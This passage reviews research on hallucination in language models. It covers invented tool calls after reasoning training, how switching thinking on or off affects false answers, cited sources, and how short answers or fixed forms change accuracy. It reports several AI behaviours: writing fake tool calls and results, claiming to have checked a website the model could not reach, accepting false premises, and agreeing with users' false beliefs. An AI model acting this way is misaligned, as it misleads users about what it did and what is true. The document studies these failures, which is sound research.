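The distractor prompt may inflate the rates. It tells the model to call functions "if needed" and describes a successful weather lookup, but gives no instructions for when no function fits.

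### Training with and without written reasoning

For the main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReCall, a published method in which the model writes out its reasoning, calls tools, reads the results, and is rewarded only for the outcome. The training problems, called SynTool, are artificial tasks that require tools, and the right tools are always available. Over about 1,200 training steps, the model's reward on separate SynTool problems doubled, while its hallucination rate rose to 90% without tools and 100% with a distractor.

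Two things can rise together during training without one causing the other. The 2026 version therefore adds a second training run that uses the same data, reward and settings, but has the model call tools without writing any reasoning first.

| Version of the model | No tool | Distractor | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
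| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

This is good evidence that written reasoning contributed to the invented tools, at least in this model, but it is less clear how. The version that reasoned also learned the task much better, and the task rewards calling tools and never rewards declining. Reasoning may therefore have helped the model learn more thoroughly to call tools rather than decline. A fairer comparison would test the reasoning version at the point in training where its reward had also reached 0.28. Retesting the fully trained model with reasoning turned off would also separate habits stored in its weights from mistakes that arise in the chain of thought.

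A developer who left out the reasoning would have avoided most of the rise in hallucination but lost about three quarters of the improvement in tool use. The original model, which had no reasoning training, already invented tools in more than a third of its responses when no tool was available.

Yin and colleagues also checked whether the training had damaged the model more generally. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 62.4 to 59.8, while its score on a test of tool use over several turns rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who looked only at these tests would have concluded that the model had become better at using tools and missed the problem.

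In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model without tools for about 400 steps on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The model got better at mathematics, but its hallucination rate rose in both tool conditions. They think that rewarding confident step-by-step reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper with no new experiments, offers a simpler explanation, that the same reward that makes models stop refusing unanswerable maths problems also makes them stop refusing requests that need a missing tool. But the reward is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the SynTool run without written reasoning had the same reward and raised hallucination much less. Repeating the maths training without written reasoning, and again with some credit for declining to answer,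 would help separate the two explanations.

### Distilled models and thinking modes

The researchers then compared existing models that had acquired reasoning in other ways. Two were distillations of R1, and two were Qwen3 models tested with thinking mode off and on. The remaining comparisons paired an ordinary model with a separately released reasoning version.

| Model | Source of reasoning | No tool, without → with reasoning | Distractor, without → with reasoning |
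|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distillation from R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation from R1 | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking mode | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking mode | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | Separate model | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B (2507) | Separate model | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
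| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Separate model | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 | Separate model | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

All sixteen comparisons go the same way, which is unlikely to be chance, but some of the differences are tiny. With 296 requests in each condition, Qwen3-8B's rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is only four more hallucinated responses, 16 instead of 12. Its rise in the distractor condition, from 107 to 168, is much more convincing. The two thinking-mode pairs are the cleanest comparisons in the table because the weights stay the same, but three of their four increases are small.

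The choice of model matters more here than whether thinking is switched on. Qwen3-8B with thinking on invented a tool in 5.4% of no-tool responses, compared with 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. Someone worried about invented tools would do better to replace the older model than to avoid reasoning.

### What changed inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a new set of numbers, called a representation. Yin and colleagues ran the same inputs through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after the maths training and compared the representations layer by layer. They used centered kernel alignment, which roughly measures whether inputs that had similar representations before training still do. It runs from 0 for completely different patterns of similarity to 1 for identical ones.

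The score stayed above 0.9 in every layer for maths problems but fell below 0.75 in early and middle layers for the tool requests. Yin and colleagues call this drop a collapse of tool-related representations.

The measurement shows that the model processes tool requests differently after maths training, but not that this change makes it invent tools. To test that, someone would have to restore the old representations and see whether the model stopped inventing tools. The change may not be specific to tools either, since other text unlike school mathematics might show the same drop.

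An appendix gives another reason for doubt. The ReCall model hallucinated in nearly every response, yet its scores for SynTool problems and maths problems dropped by similar amounts, to about 0.87 in the first few layers. Severe tool hallucination therefore occurred without such a lopsided change, although SynTool problems are not the same as requests for missing tools.

Yin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell correct responses from hallucinated ones using the model's internal activity. It worked best on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Its accuracy there exceeded 64% from layer 20 onward, compared with 50% for guessing. This modest signal appears in the late layers, where the model is close to choosing its next word, so we would expect some difference between a model about to call a tool and one about to decline. The researchers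 acknowledge that they don't have a complete causal explanation.

A separate study, *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026), found much stronger signals. In six models with up to 14 billion parameters, the activity of a few neurons, the small units inside each layer, predicted needless tool calls before the model had written anything. But when the detector used a few percent of all the neurons, a random selection predicted the calls almost as well as a deliberate one. Altering the neurons the detector relied on had no clearer effect than altering others, so neurons that help predict an error don't necessarily cause it.

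### Two attempted remedies

Yin and colleagues tried to repair the ReCall model in two ways. First, they added a sentence to the system prompt: "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." The hallucination rate fell only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5% without tools and from 100% to 98.9% with a distractor, and the reward fell from 0.45 to 0.44.

This is a weak test of prompting. The sentence doesn't forbid a model from using a calculator to look up the weather, because the calculator has been provided, and it doesn't tell the model to admit that it can't help. A more explicit prompt might do better, as one did in AbstentionBench. But *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tried several prompts on other models and also found that they didn't selectively remove unnecessary calls. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool didn't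 fix this either.

The other remedy was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Take the log-probability that the model gives the better response, subtract the log-probability it gives the worse one, and call the result m. Let m₀ be the same difference in a frozen copy of the original model. For each pair, training reduces

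−log σ(β(m − m₀))

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss shrinks as m rises above m₀, so the model learns to favour the better response more than the original model did. Suppose the original model was four times as likely to write a particular fabrication as an honest admission. If training makes the two equally likely, m − m₀ is log 4, or about 1.39.

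In some pairs, the necessary tool was missing, and the better response admitted this while the worse one invented the tool and its output. To stop the model from becoming too passive, other pairs made the tool available, and the better response used it while the worse one refused.

DPO cut hallucination to 55.8% without tools and 71.4% with a distractor, but the reward fell to 0.34. It undid about three fifths of the rise in hallucination that reasoning training had caused, and about half of the gain in reward. After DPO, the model still used tools better than the original model but also invented them more often.

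### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing tool hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. Their figures are consistent with this, since ranking all five versions of the model by reward gives the same order as ranking them by hallucination rate. But they tested only two remedies, one added sentence and one DPO-trained model, and the failure of both can't show that every remedy must fail.

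The reward also makes a trade-off likely. Every SynTool task needs tools, so a model that becomes generally reluctant to call them will lose reward unless it learns to recognize when a suitable tool is present. DPO may have made the model too reluctant without teaching it well enough to recognize when tools are suitable, and different preference pairs or a different β might have changed the balance.

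The researchers list other approaches they didn't try, including rewards for individual steps. They also didn't mix missing-tool problems into the reasoning training and reward the model for declining them. A similar method restored refusals in mathematics, and other researchers claim that this kind of training can avoid the trade-off. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* proposes another method, Relign, designed for tool calls.

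Ke and colleagues offer the most direct counterexample. Their system checks a model's internal activity just before it responds. If a detector predicts a needless call, the system shifts that activity to make a call less likely, and if it predicts that the model will fail to call a tool it needs, the system makes a call more likely. Otherwise it does not intervene. Averaged over six models, needless calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, while correct calls on tasks that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Steering the model on every request, without the detector, reduced invented calls but made the model somewhat less capable.

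These were ordinary models or models with thinking switched off, so the method might not work on a model as badly affected as ReCall. Ke and colleagues also checked only whether the model made a call. A model that skipped the call and made up the restaurant's address would pass their test but fail SimpleToolHalluBench.

That difference in scoring may explain another disagreement. Ke and colleagues used the same two conditions but found that thinking made Qwen3 models *less* likely to make a needless tool call and more likely to omit a necessary one. Thinking might reduce tool calls but increase unsupported direct answers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

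Developers can also use software outside the model to catch some calls to invented tools. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes a system that lists the valid tools at every step, rejects any call to an unknown one and returns an error the model can read. About 5% of its fine-tuning examples show a model recovering from such an error. Invented calls fell from about 8% after fine-tuning to under 1% after reinforcement learning, whereas in the ReCall experiment they rose sharply during reinforcement learning. These checks can't catch a call to a real but irrelevant tool, or an answer the model makes up without calling any tool.

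Yin and colleagues ran their controlled training experiments on a single 7-billion-parameter model, and their test uses single requests, whereas real agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) often make long sequences of calls. Evidence from more varied tasks is mixed. *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports that switching on thinking made three Qwen models worse at selecting the right tools from a large collection. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) tested models operating a computer. Adding tools helped a reasoning model but hurt its non-reasoning counterpart, which also stopped too early more often.

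Anthropic has tested its Claude models on requests that required unavailable tools. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, Claude Mythos Preview responded honestly 84.8% of the time. The previous best was 61.8%, from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had scored higher than larger Claude models. Earlier Claude models often wrote fake tool calls and results, while Mythos explained that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative. Mythos also answered far more factual questions correctly than the earlier models did, so Anthropic does not seem to have weakened the model to make it more honest.

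## Turning thinking off, down or up in the same model

Yin and colleagues compared Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, using the same weights. Many commercial models offer a similar switch, an effort setting or a token limit for thinking. Users can change these settings for every question, so this is the easiest way to reduce a model's reasoning.

Comparing settings of one model avoids the differences in data and training rewards that made it hard to say why o3 hallucinated more than o1, or R1 more than V3. However, any habit of guessing that the model learned in reasoning training may remain when thinking is turned off or down.

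### Thinking on and off

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) compared five models with thinking off and on. For GPT-5 mini, "off" means its minimal setting, which produces few or no reasoning tokens. They asked the models 800 questions from SimpleQA and all 824 from FRAMES. FRAMES questions often require several facts, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" None of the models could search the web.

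Each cell gives the result with thinking off, then on. The last two columns follow from the published figures for right and wrong answers.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, out of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 mini | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% | 3% → 37% | 85% → 65% |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% → 29% | 29% → 59% | 58% → 12% | 70% → 67% |
| SimpleQA | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% → 28% | 38% → 46% | 40% → 26% | 62% → 62% |
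| SimpleQA | Qwen3-8B | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 19% → 67% | 95% → 90% |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-14B | 4% → 3% | 49% → 33% | 47% → 64% | 92% → 91% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 mini | 22% → 47% | 62% → 31% | 16% → 22% | 74% → 40% |
| FRAMES | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% → 51% | 25% → 35% | 58% → 14% | 60% → 40% |
| FRAMES | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% → 55% | 42% → 38% | 8% → 7% | 45% → 41% |
| FRAMES | Qwen3-8B | 8% → 17% | 64% → 37% | 27% → 46% | 89% → 69% |
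| FRAMES | Qwen3-14B | 9% → 18% | 37% → 34% | 54% → 48% | 81% → 65% |

On SimpleQA, thinking mostly changed how many questions the models attempted. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 42% of them with thinking off and 88% with it on. It got roughly two thirds of its attempts wrong either way, so its false answers doubled. Qwen3-8B declined a fifth of the questions with thinking off and two thirds with it on. Its false answers fell by more than half, but it got no more questions right. GPT-5 mini was the only model whose attempts became much more reliable with thinking on.

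On FRAMES, the share of attempts that were wrong fell by 4 points in Claude Sonnet 4 and by 16 to 34 points in the other four models. This makes sense, because a model that writes out its steps can work out that Picasso died in 1973 before it looks for the album.

The prompts differed between models, so comparing one model with another is risky. Zhao and colleagues told most models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined to answer more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped that instruction for those two. The prompt's wording apparently affected how often models declined at least as much as thinking did.

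### Thinking for longer

Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of thinking in twelve models. They changed the effort setting or the token budget where a model had one. For the open Qwen3 and R1-distilled models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking.

Extra thinking soon stopped raising accuracy. On FRAMES, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each gained 5 points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort, although their chains of thought tripled in length. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 18 points as its average chain grew from 200 to 610 tokens, but that was because the smallest budget cut off its thinking and it then declined to answer.

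False answers often became more common when models thought for longer. From low to high effort, the share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly rose by 12 percentage points in o3-mini, by more than 15 in GPT-5 mini and by 25 in gpt-oss-20b. With longer thinking, the share fell by about 4 points in Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 in a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most of the other models showed no clear trend.

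GPT-5 mini's results suggest that a little thinking can be better than either none or a lot. It got 82% of SimpleQA questions wrong at its minimal setting and 41% wrong at low effort, with reasoning chains of about 300 tokens. At high effort, with chains of about 3,300 tokens, it got more than 55% wrong.

Most of these changes came from shifts in the models' willingness to answer. When gpt-oss-20b gave a false answer only at high effort, it had declined the same question at low effort in 95% of cases. When Grok-3 mini gave a false answer only at low effort, it declined at high effort in 93% of cases and answered correctly in the other 7%. So longer thinking led gpt-oss-20b to answer falsely where it had declined and Grok-3 mini to decline where it had answered falsely, and it seldom turned a false answer into a correct one.

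### Why thinking can help with a simple fact

A question like where Oasis played their first gig has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that models store many facts they can't readily recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it continue the text, with thinking off. They then asked about the fact in both directions without that context, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

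GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They couldn't reliably recall between a quarter and a third of the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with it. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts the model hadn't stored, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that reasoning can't supply a birthday the model never learned.

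These gains probably reduced false answers too. Fewer than 5% of the responses were refusals, partial answers or other responses that couldn't be graded, so most of the additional right answers must have replaced wrong ones. But Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. A model has probably stored a smaller share of the facts in a test like SimpleQA, which leaves less for thinking to recover.

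Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in *Thinking to Recall*. One possibility is that the words in the chain of thought don't matter. Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers before it answers, so even meaningless text provides extra computation. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains of thought with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original chain.

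| Test | Thinking off | Filler text | Real thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and EntityQuestions consists of simple questions built from templates. When the researchers scored a single answer per question, the filler gave most of the benefit of real thinking. It fell further short when they allowed up to 100 attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

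The content of the chain explains much of the rest. Gemini named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned thinking off again and gave the model the facts from its own chain, leaving out any that revealed the answer, and it answered correctly. When they gave it the same amount of meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king. They call this effect factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the missing one easier to recall.

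The two studies share two authors and rely heavily on Google's models, so they aren't fully independent. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a compatible result when they added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models, which would have thought before answering anyway. Recall of facts still improved slightly, by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two tests for gpt-oss-20b, while performance in mathematics did not. They suspect that reasoning training had already taught the models to use thinking well for mathematics but not for recalling facts.

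### How thinking can build a case for a wrong answer

The related facts in a chain of thought come from the model, so they can be false. Zhao and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and answered "I don't know". At high effort, it considered several other years and tentatively proposed 2005. It then wrote that it knew the list of Fellows on the society's website and that Mylopoulos was on the 2005 list. The model had no access to any website, and 2005 was wrong.

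Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A model conditions on everything it has written so far, so an invented confirmation could easily raise the probability it assigns to the earlier guess. But this chain is one of only a few that they read by hand, and it may not show how the model actually arrived at 2005.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash verify every extracted fact with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with a false one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

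Hard questions could explain part of this gap, because they make both the intermediate facts and the final answer more likely to be wrong. When the researchers compared chains written for the same question, those with a false fact still led to wrong answers more often, though the difference appears much smaller. Even this doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer. To test that, someone would have to insert false facts into otherwise sound chains and check whether the final answers got worse.

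Gekhman and colleagues also estimated that keeping only chains whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. This gain is modest, given that the method needs a web search for every fact in the chain and a single search might find the answer directly. The researchers see more promise in using such checks during training to reward chains with true intermediate facts, as Li and Ng did with FSPO.

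### Long answers that cite sources

All these tests require answers of only a few words. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested longer answers, using 950 opening questions about law, published research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model wrote a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation had three rounds. The tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming.

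An automated judge then searched the web for the source and read it, even if it was a PDF. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support the claim. In the researchers' example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper states that the answers should not change over time. For programming, the judge marked a whole response as hallucinated if it used a software package or function that doesn't exist. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time about whether the source was genuine and 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim.

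The table gives hallucination rates as a share of the claims checked or, for programming, of all responses. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a later model than the V3 that Vectara tested, and it has separate modes for answering directly and for thinking.

| Model and setting | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking off | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
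| GPT-5, thinking on | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking off | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking on | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking and web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 56.4% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
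| Claude Opus 4.5, no web search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These rates are high partly because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. Thinking lowered the average by 7 points in GPT-5 and 5 in GPT-5.2, and made no real difference in DeepSeek-V3.2. Web search lowered it more, by another 16 points in GPT-5.2 and by half in Claude Opus 4.5.

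Search mainly reduced invented sources. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a false or incorrect reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims. Fan and colleagues attribute this lack of support partly to research papers being available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no thinking, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate barely changed, from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* notes that stronger reasoning can produce longer responses with more claims, and so more chances to be wrong.

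The researchers checked at most five claims per response. Claude Opus 4.5's responses were shorter at low effort and often contained fewer than five, so they checked 1,184 claims at low effort and 1,454 at high effort. Multiplying these counts by the hallucination rates gives about 547 hallucinated claims at low effort and 651 at high effort. A reader would see more unsupported claims at high effort, despite the slightly lower rate, along with more supported ones. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives about 588 hallucinated claims without thinking and 380 at high effort, because its rate fell enough to outweigh the extra claims.

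Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared in later answers. An early false claim in a chain of thought may influence what follows in a similar way.

Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about works of art and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models declined to answer more readily when the item was invented and tended to guess when it was obscure. Thinking made GPT-5.2 decline more often, especially on obscure items, but made DeepSeek's model decline less often. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning reduces abstention therefore doesn't hold for every model.

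### What switching thinking off costs, by type of question

Turning thinking off reduced false answers to SimpleQA's short factual questions in only two of the five models Zhao and colleagues tested. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a user who turned thinking off would get 30 fewer false answers per 100 questions, but also 16 fewer right ones. Turning it off is worthwhile if a false answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

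But Gemini could have roughly matched this result with thinking on by skipping questions at random. If it had attempted only 42% of them, it would have got about 14% of all questions right and 28% wrong, almost exactly what it scored with thinking off. If it could identify doubtful answers better than chance, it could have done better by declining those questions. The other three models gave more false answers with thinking off, and GPT-5 mini also gave fewer right ones.

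Turning thinking off reduces recall more for obscure facts than for familiar ones. Among facts that Gemini 3 Pro had stored, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking improved recall by 20 points for those from the least visited Wikipedia pages and by 11 points for those from the most visited. Thinking also helped GPT-5 more on reversed questions, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk, than on direct ones, with gains of 19 and 12 points. Someone who asks mostly about well-known facts would lose less by turning thinking off and would get faster, cheaper answers.

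Reducing thinking is a bad choice for questions that combine several facts. On the FRAMES benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 10 fewer false answers per 100 questions with thinking off, but also 34 fewer right ones, so turning it off is worthwhile only if a false answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. The other four models gave fewer right answers and more false ones with less thinking.

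For long answers with citations, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were usually more accurate with thinking on, but a user who can turn on web search should do that first. The case for less thinking is strongest when a question lacks necessary information or requires a tool the model doesn't have. In AbstentionBench and in Yin and colleagues' tests, more thinking made some open models less likely to decline such requests.

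## Shorter, plainer and more constrained answers

A developer can also restrict a model's answers without changing its reasoning. The model might have to answer in a few words, fill in a form, always choose the most likely next word, or use only documents that the user supplies. Most of these restrictions need only a line in the prompt or a changed setting. Some of them make false answers more common, even though they sound cautious.

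### Short answers and false premises

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling models to be brief makes them repeat more falsehoods. The researchers work for Giskard, a French company that sells tests of AI systems. They turned satirical articles and joke posts from sites such as The Onion and Le Gorafi into 876 questions in English, French and Spanish, and asked 17 models the questions as if they were serious.

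About half of the questions came with a neutral prompt, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user". The rest came with a request to answer concisely, briefly or in a few words. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. An answer failed if it presented the satirical claim as true or accepted a made-up premise.

Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse with the concise prompts. The largest drop was in Gemini 1.5 Pro, which resisted the false claim 84% of the time with neutral prompts and 64% with concise ones, according to PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way*. GPT-4o fell from 74% to 63%. The other nine that got significantly worse were three Claude models, two Mistral models, Grok 2, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. The six with no significant change were the original DeepSeek-V3,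 Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Max.

One of the questions is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins the elections. No country had such a plan, but a model answered that Italy did, under a secret agreement called "Colère" between President Macron and Giorgia Meloni. Dora (2025) argues in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's post on the results, that a model told to be brief has no space to point out the false premise, explain the error and give accurate information.

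That overstates the problem, because "No such plan exists" is only four words long, and the judges were told to accept either that answer or a statement that the model knew of no such plan. It seems more likely that when a question asks for a country and the prompt asks for a few words, the natural reply is the name of a country. If so, a developer might avoid much of the harm by also telling the model to say when a question rests on a mistake. Le Jeune and colleagues didn't try a prompt like that.

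The scoring also counts "Italy" and the whole invented agreement as one failure each, although the second contains several more false claims. The drop in scores therefore means that more answers treated the satire as true, but users may not have read more false statements. The paper reports the effect of brevity only for the satirical questions, so we don't know whether asking for concise answers made them worse on ordinary questions about news or facts from Wikipedia.

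None of the 17 models was a reasoning model. A later round of the same benchmark included reasoning models, and *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that they were better at rejecting a false claim stated directly, but no better when a question merely assumed one. It gives no new figures for concise prompts. Brevity might do reasoning models less harm, because they can examine the premise in their chain of thought before writing a short answer, but this has not been tested.

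Plainness of tone is separate from length. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made more factual errors than the originals and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Models retrained to sound colder, as a control, did about as well as the originals. Making an ordinary model colder therefore seems to improve its accuracy little, if at all.

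### Long answers and the number of claims

In a description of a person or topic, a shorter answer mostly leaves out extra detail, and here brevity does help. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. A program split each biography into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia, then against Google results if it found no support in Wikipedia.

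At 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were right, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus, the share fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

The number of false claims rises much faster than these percentages. If a 100-word biography contained 20 claims and a 500-word one contained 100, the expected number of false claims would rise from about one to between nine and ten.

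Longer answers would contain more errors even if every claim were equally reliable. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with 5 claims is entirely right 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and an answer with 20 claims only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The expected share of false claims is 5% in both. The shorter answer is much better for someone who needs one answer without any errors, but someone who collects the same 20 facts through four short questions should expect as many errors as in the long answer.

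Brevity lowers the share of false claims only if the model drops the claims it is least sure of. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims that are 95% reliable on average. If 5 of them are 99% reliable, the other 15 must average 93.7%.

| Answer | Expected true claims | Expected false claims | Share false | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 claims | 19.00 | 1.00 | 5% | 36% |
| 5 claims picked at random | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5% | 77% |
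| The 5 most reliable claims | 4.95 | 0.05 | 1% | 95% |

Even when the model chooses perfectly, the reader loses about 14 true claims to avoid one false one. This may still be worthwhile for a reader who needed only five facts.

GPT-4o does seem to make this kind of choice to some extent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues considered three reasons why longer biographies were less accurate. To test whether an early mistake leads to later ones, they put an error into the opening sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The rest of the biography was about as accurate with the error (91.2% right) as without it (90.8%). They also tested whether the amount of text already written makes the model less accurate. A 200-word section about a person's career stayed at about 92.5% accuracy whether 100 or 400 words about their early life came before it.

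The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it knows well. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 words on their career, 86.0% of the facts were right. When it wrote 200 words on each in a single answer, 88.3% were right. Other pairs of topics gave similar gains. So the model tends to use its more reliable facts first, and a shorter word limit leaves out more of the less reliable ones.

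The gain is only four points between the shortest and longest biographies, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested only GPT-4o. Their checking program agreed with human reviewers on 89% of facts, so the percentages are approximate.

### Forms, fixed choices and "unknown"

A form can restrict an answer more tightly than a word limit, because it may leave no way to mark information as unknown. Dora gives the example of a software tool that needs a person's first name, surname and age. If the user supplies only the names, the model can ask for the age or make one up.

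Le Jeune and colleagues tested this by removing necessary details from users' requests. The models tended to invent the missing value instead of withholding the tool call, and removing details reduced accuracy more than the other changes they tried, such as adding extra ones. In another of their examples, a user wants Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, but the tool accepts only map coordinates, not place names. The model entered coordinates about 260 kilometres from the town.

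Some systems enforce the form through constrained decoding. Before the model chooses each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose a model working on the pizza problem with the missing number of slices would say "I don't know" 80% of the time, "3" 12% of the time and "8" 8% of the time. If the format allows only a number, the model will always guess, saying "3" 60% of the time and "8" 40% of the time, even though it has no new information about the pizza.

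The obvious fix is to add "unknown" to the permitted answers. Le Jeune and colleagues did this in a separate test of stereotypes, in which GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash read short stories and recorded the main character's age, religion, income and other attributes. Every field accepted "unknown", and the prompt told the models to use it unless the story gave clear evidence. The model still has to choose "unknown" at the right times, and training under binary grading discourages it from doing so.

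A yes-or-no answer is about as short as an answer can be. Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked whether the research supported each one. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time in mid-2025, but recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. These two figures imply that at least 76% of the hypotheses had support, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right at least that often.

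The researchers think ChatGPT tends to confirm whatever statement it receives, and a third option besides "true" and "false" might not fix that. But when they asked each question ten times, several questions got five answers of "true" and five of "false". These even splits look like uncertainty, which the format turned into definite claims.

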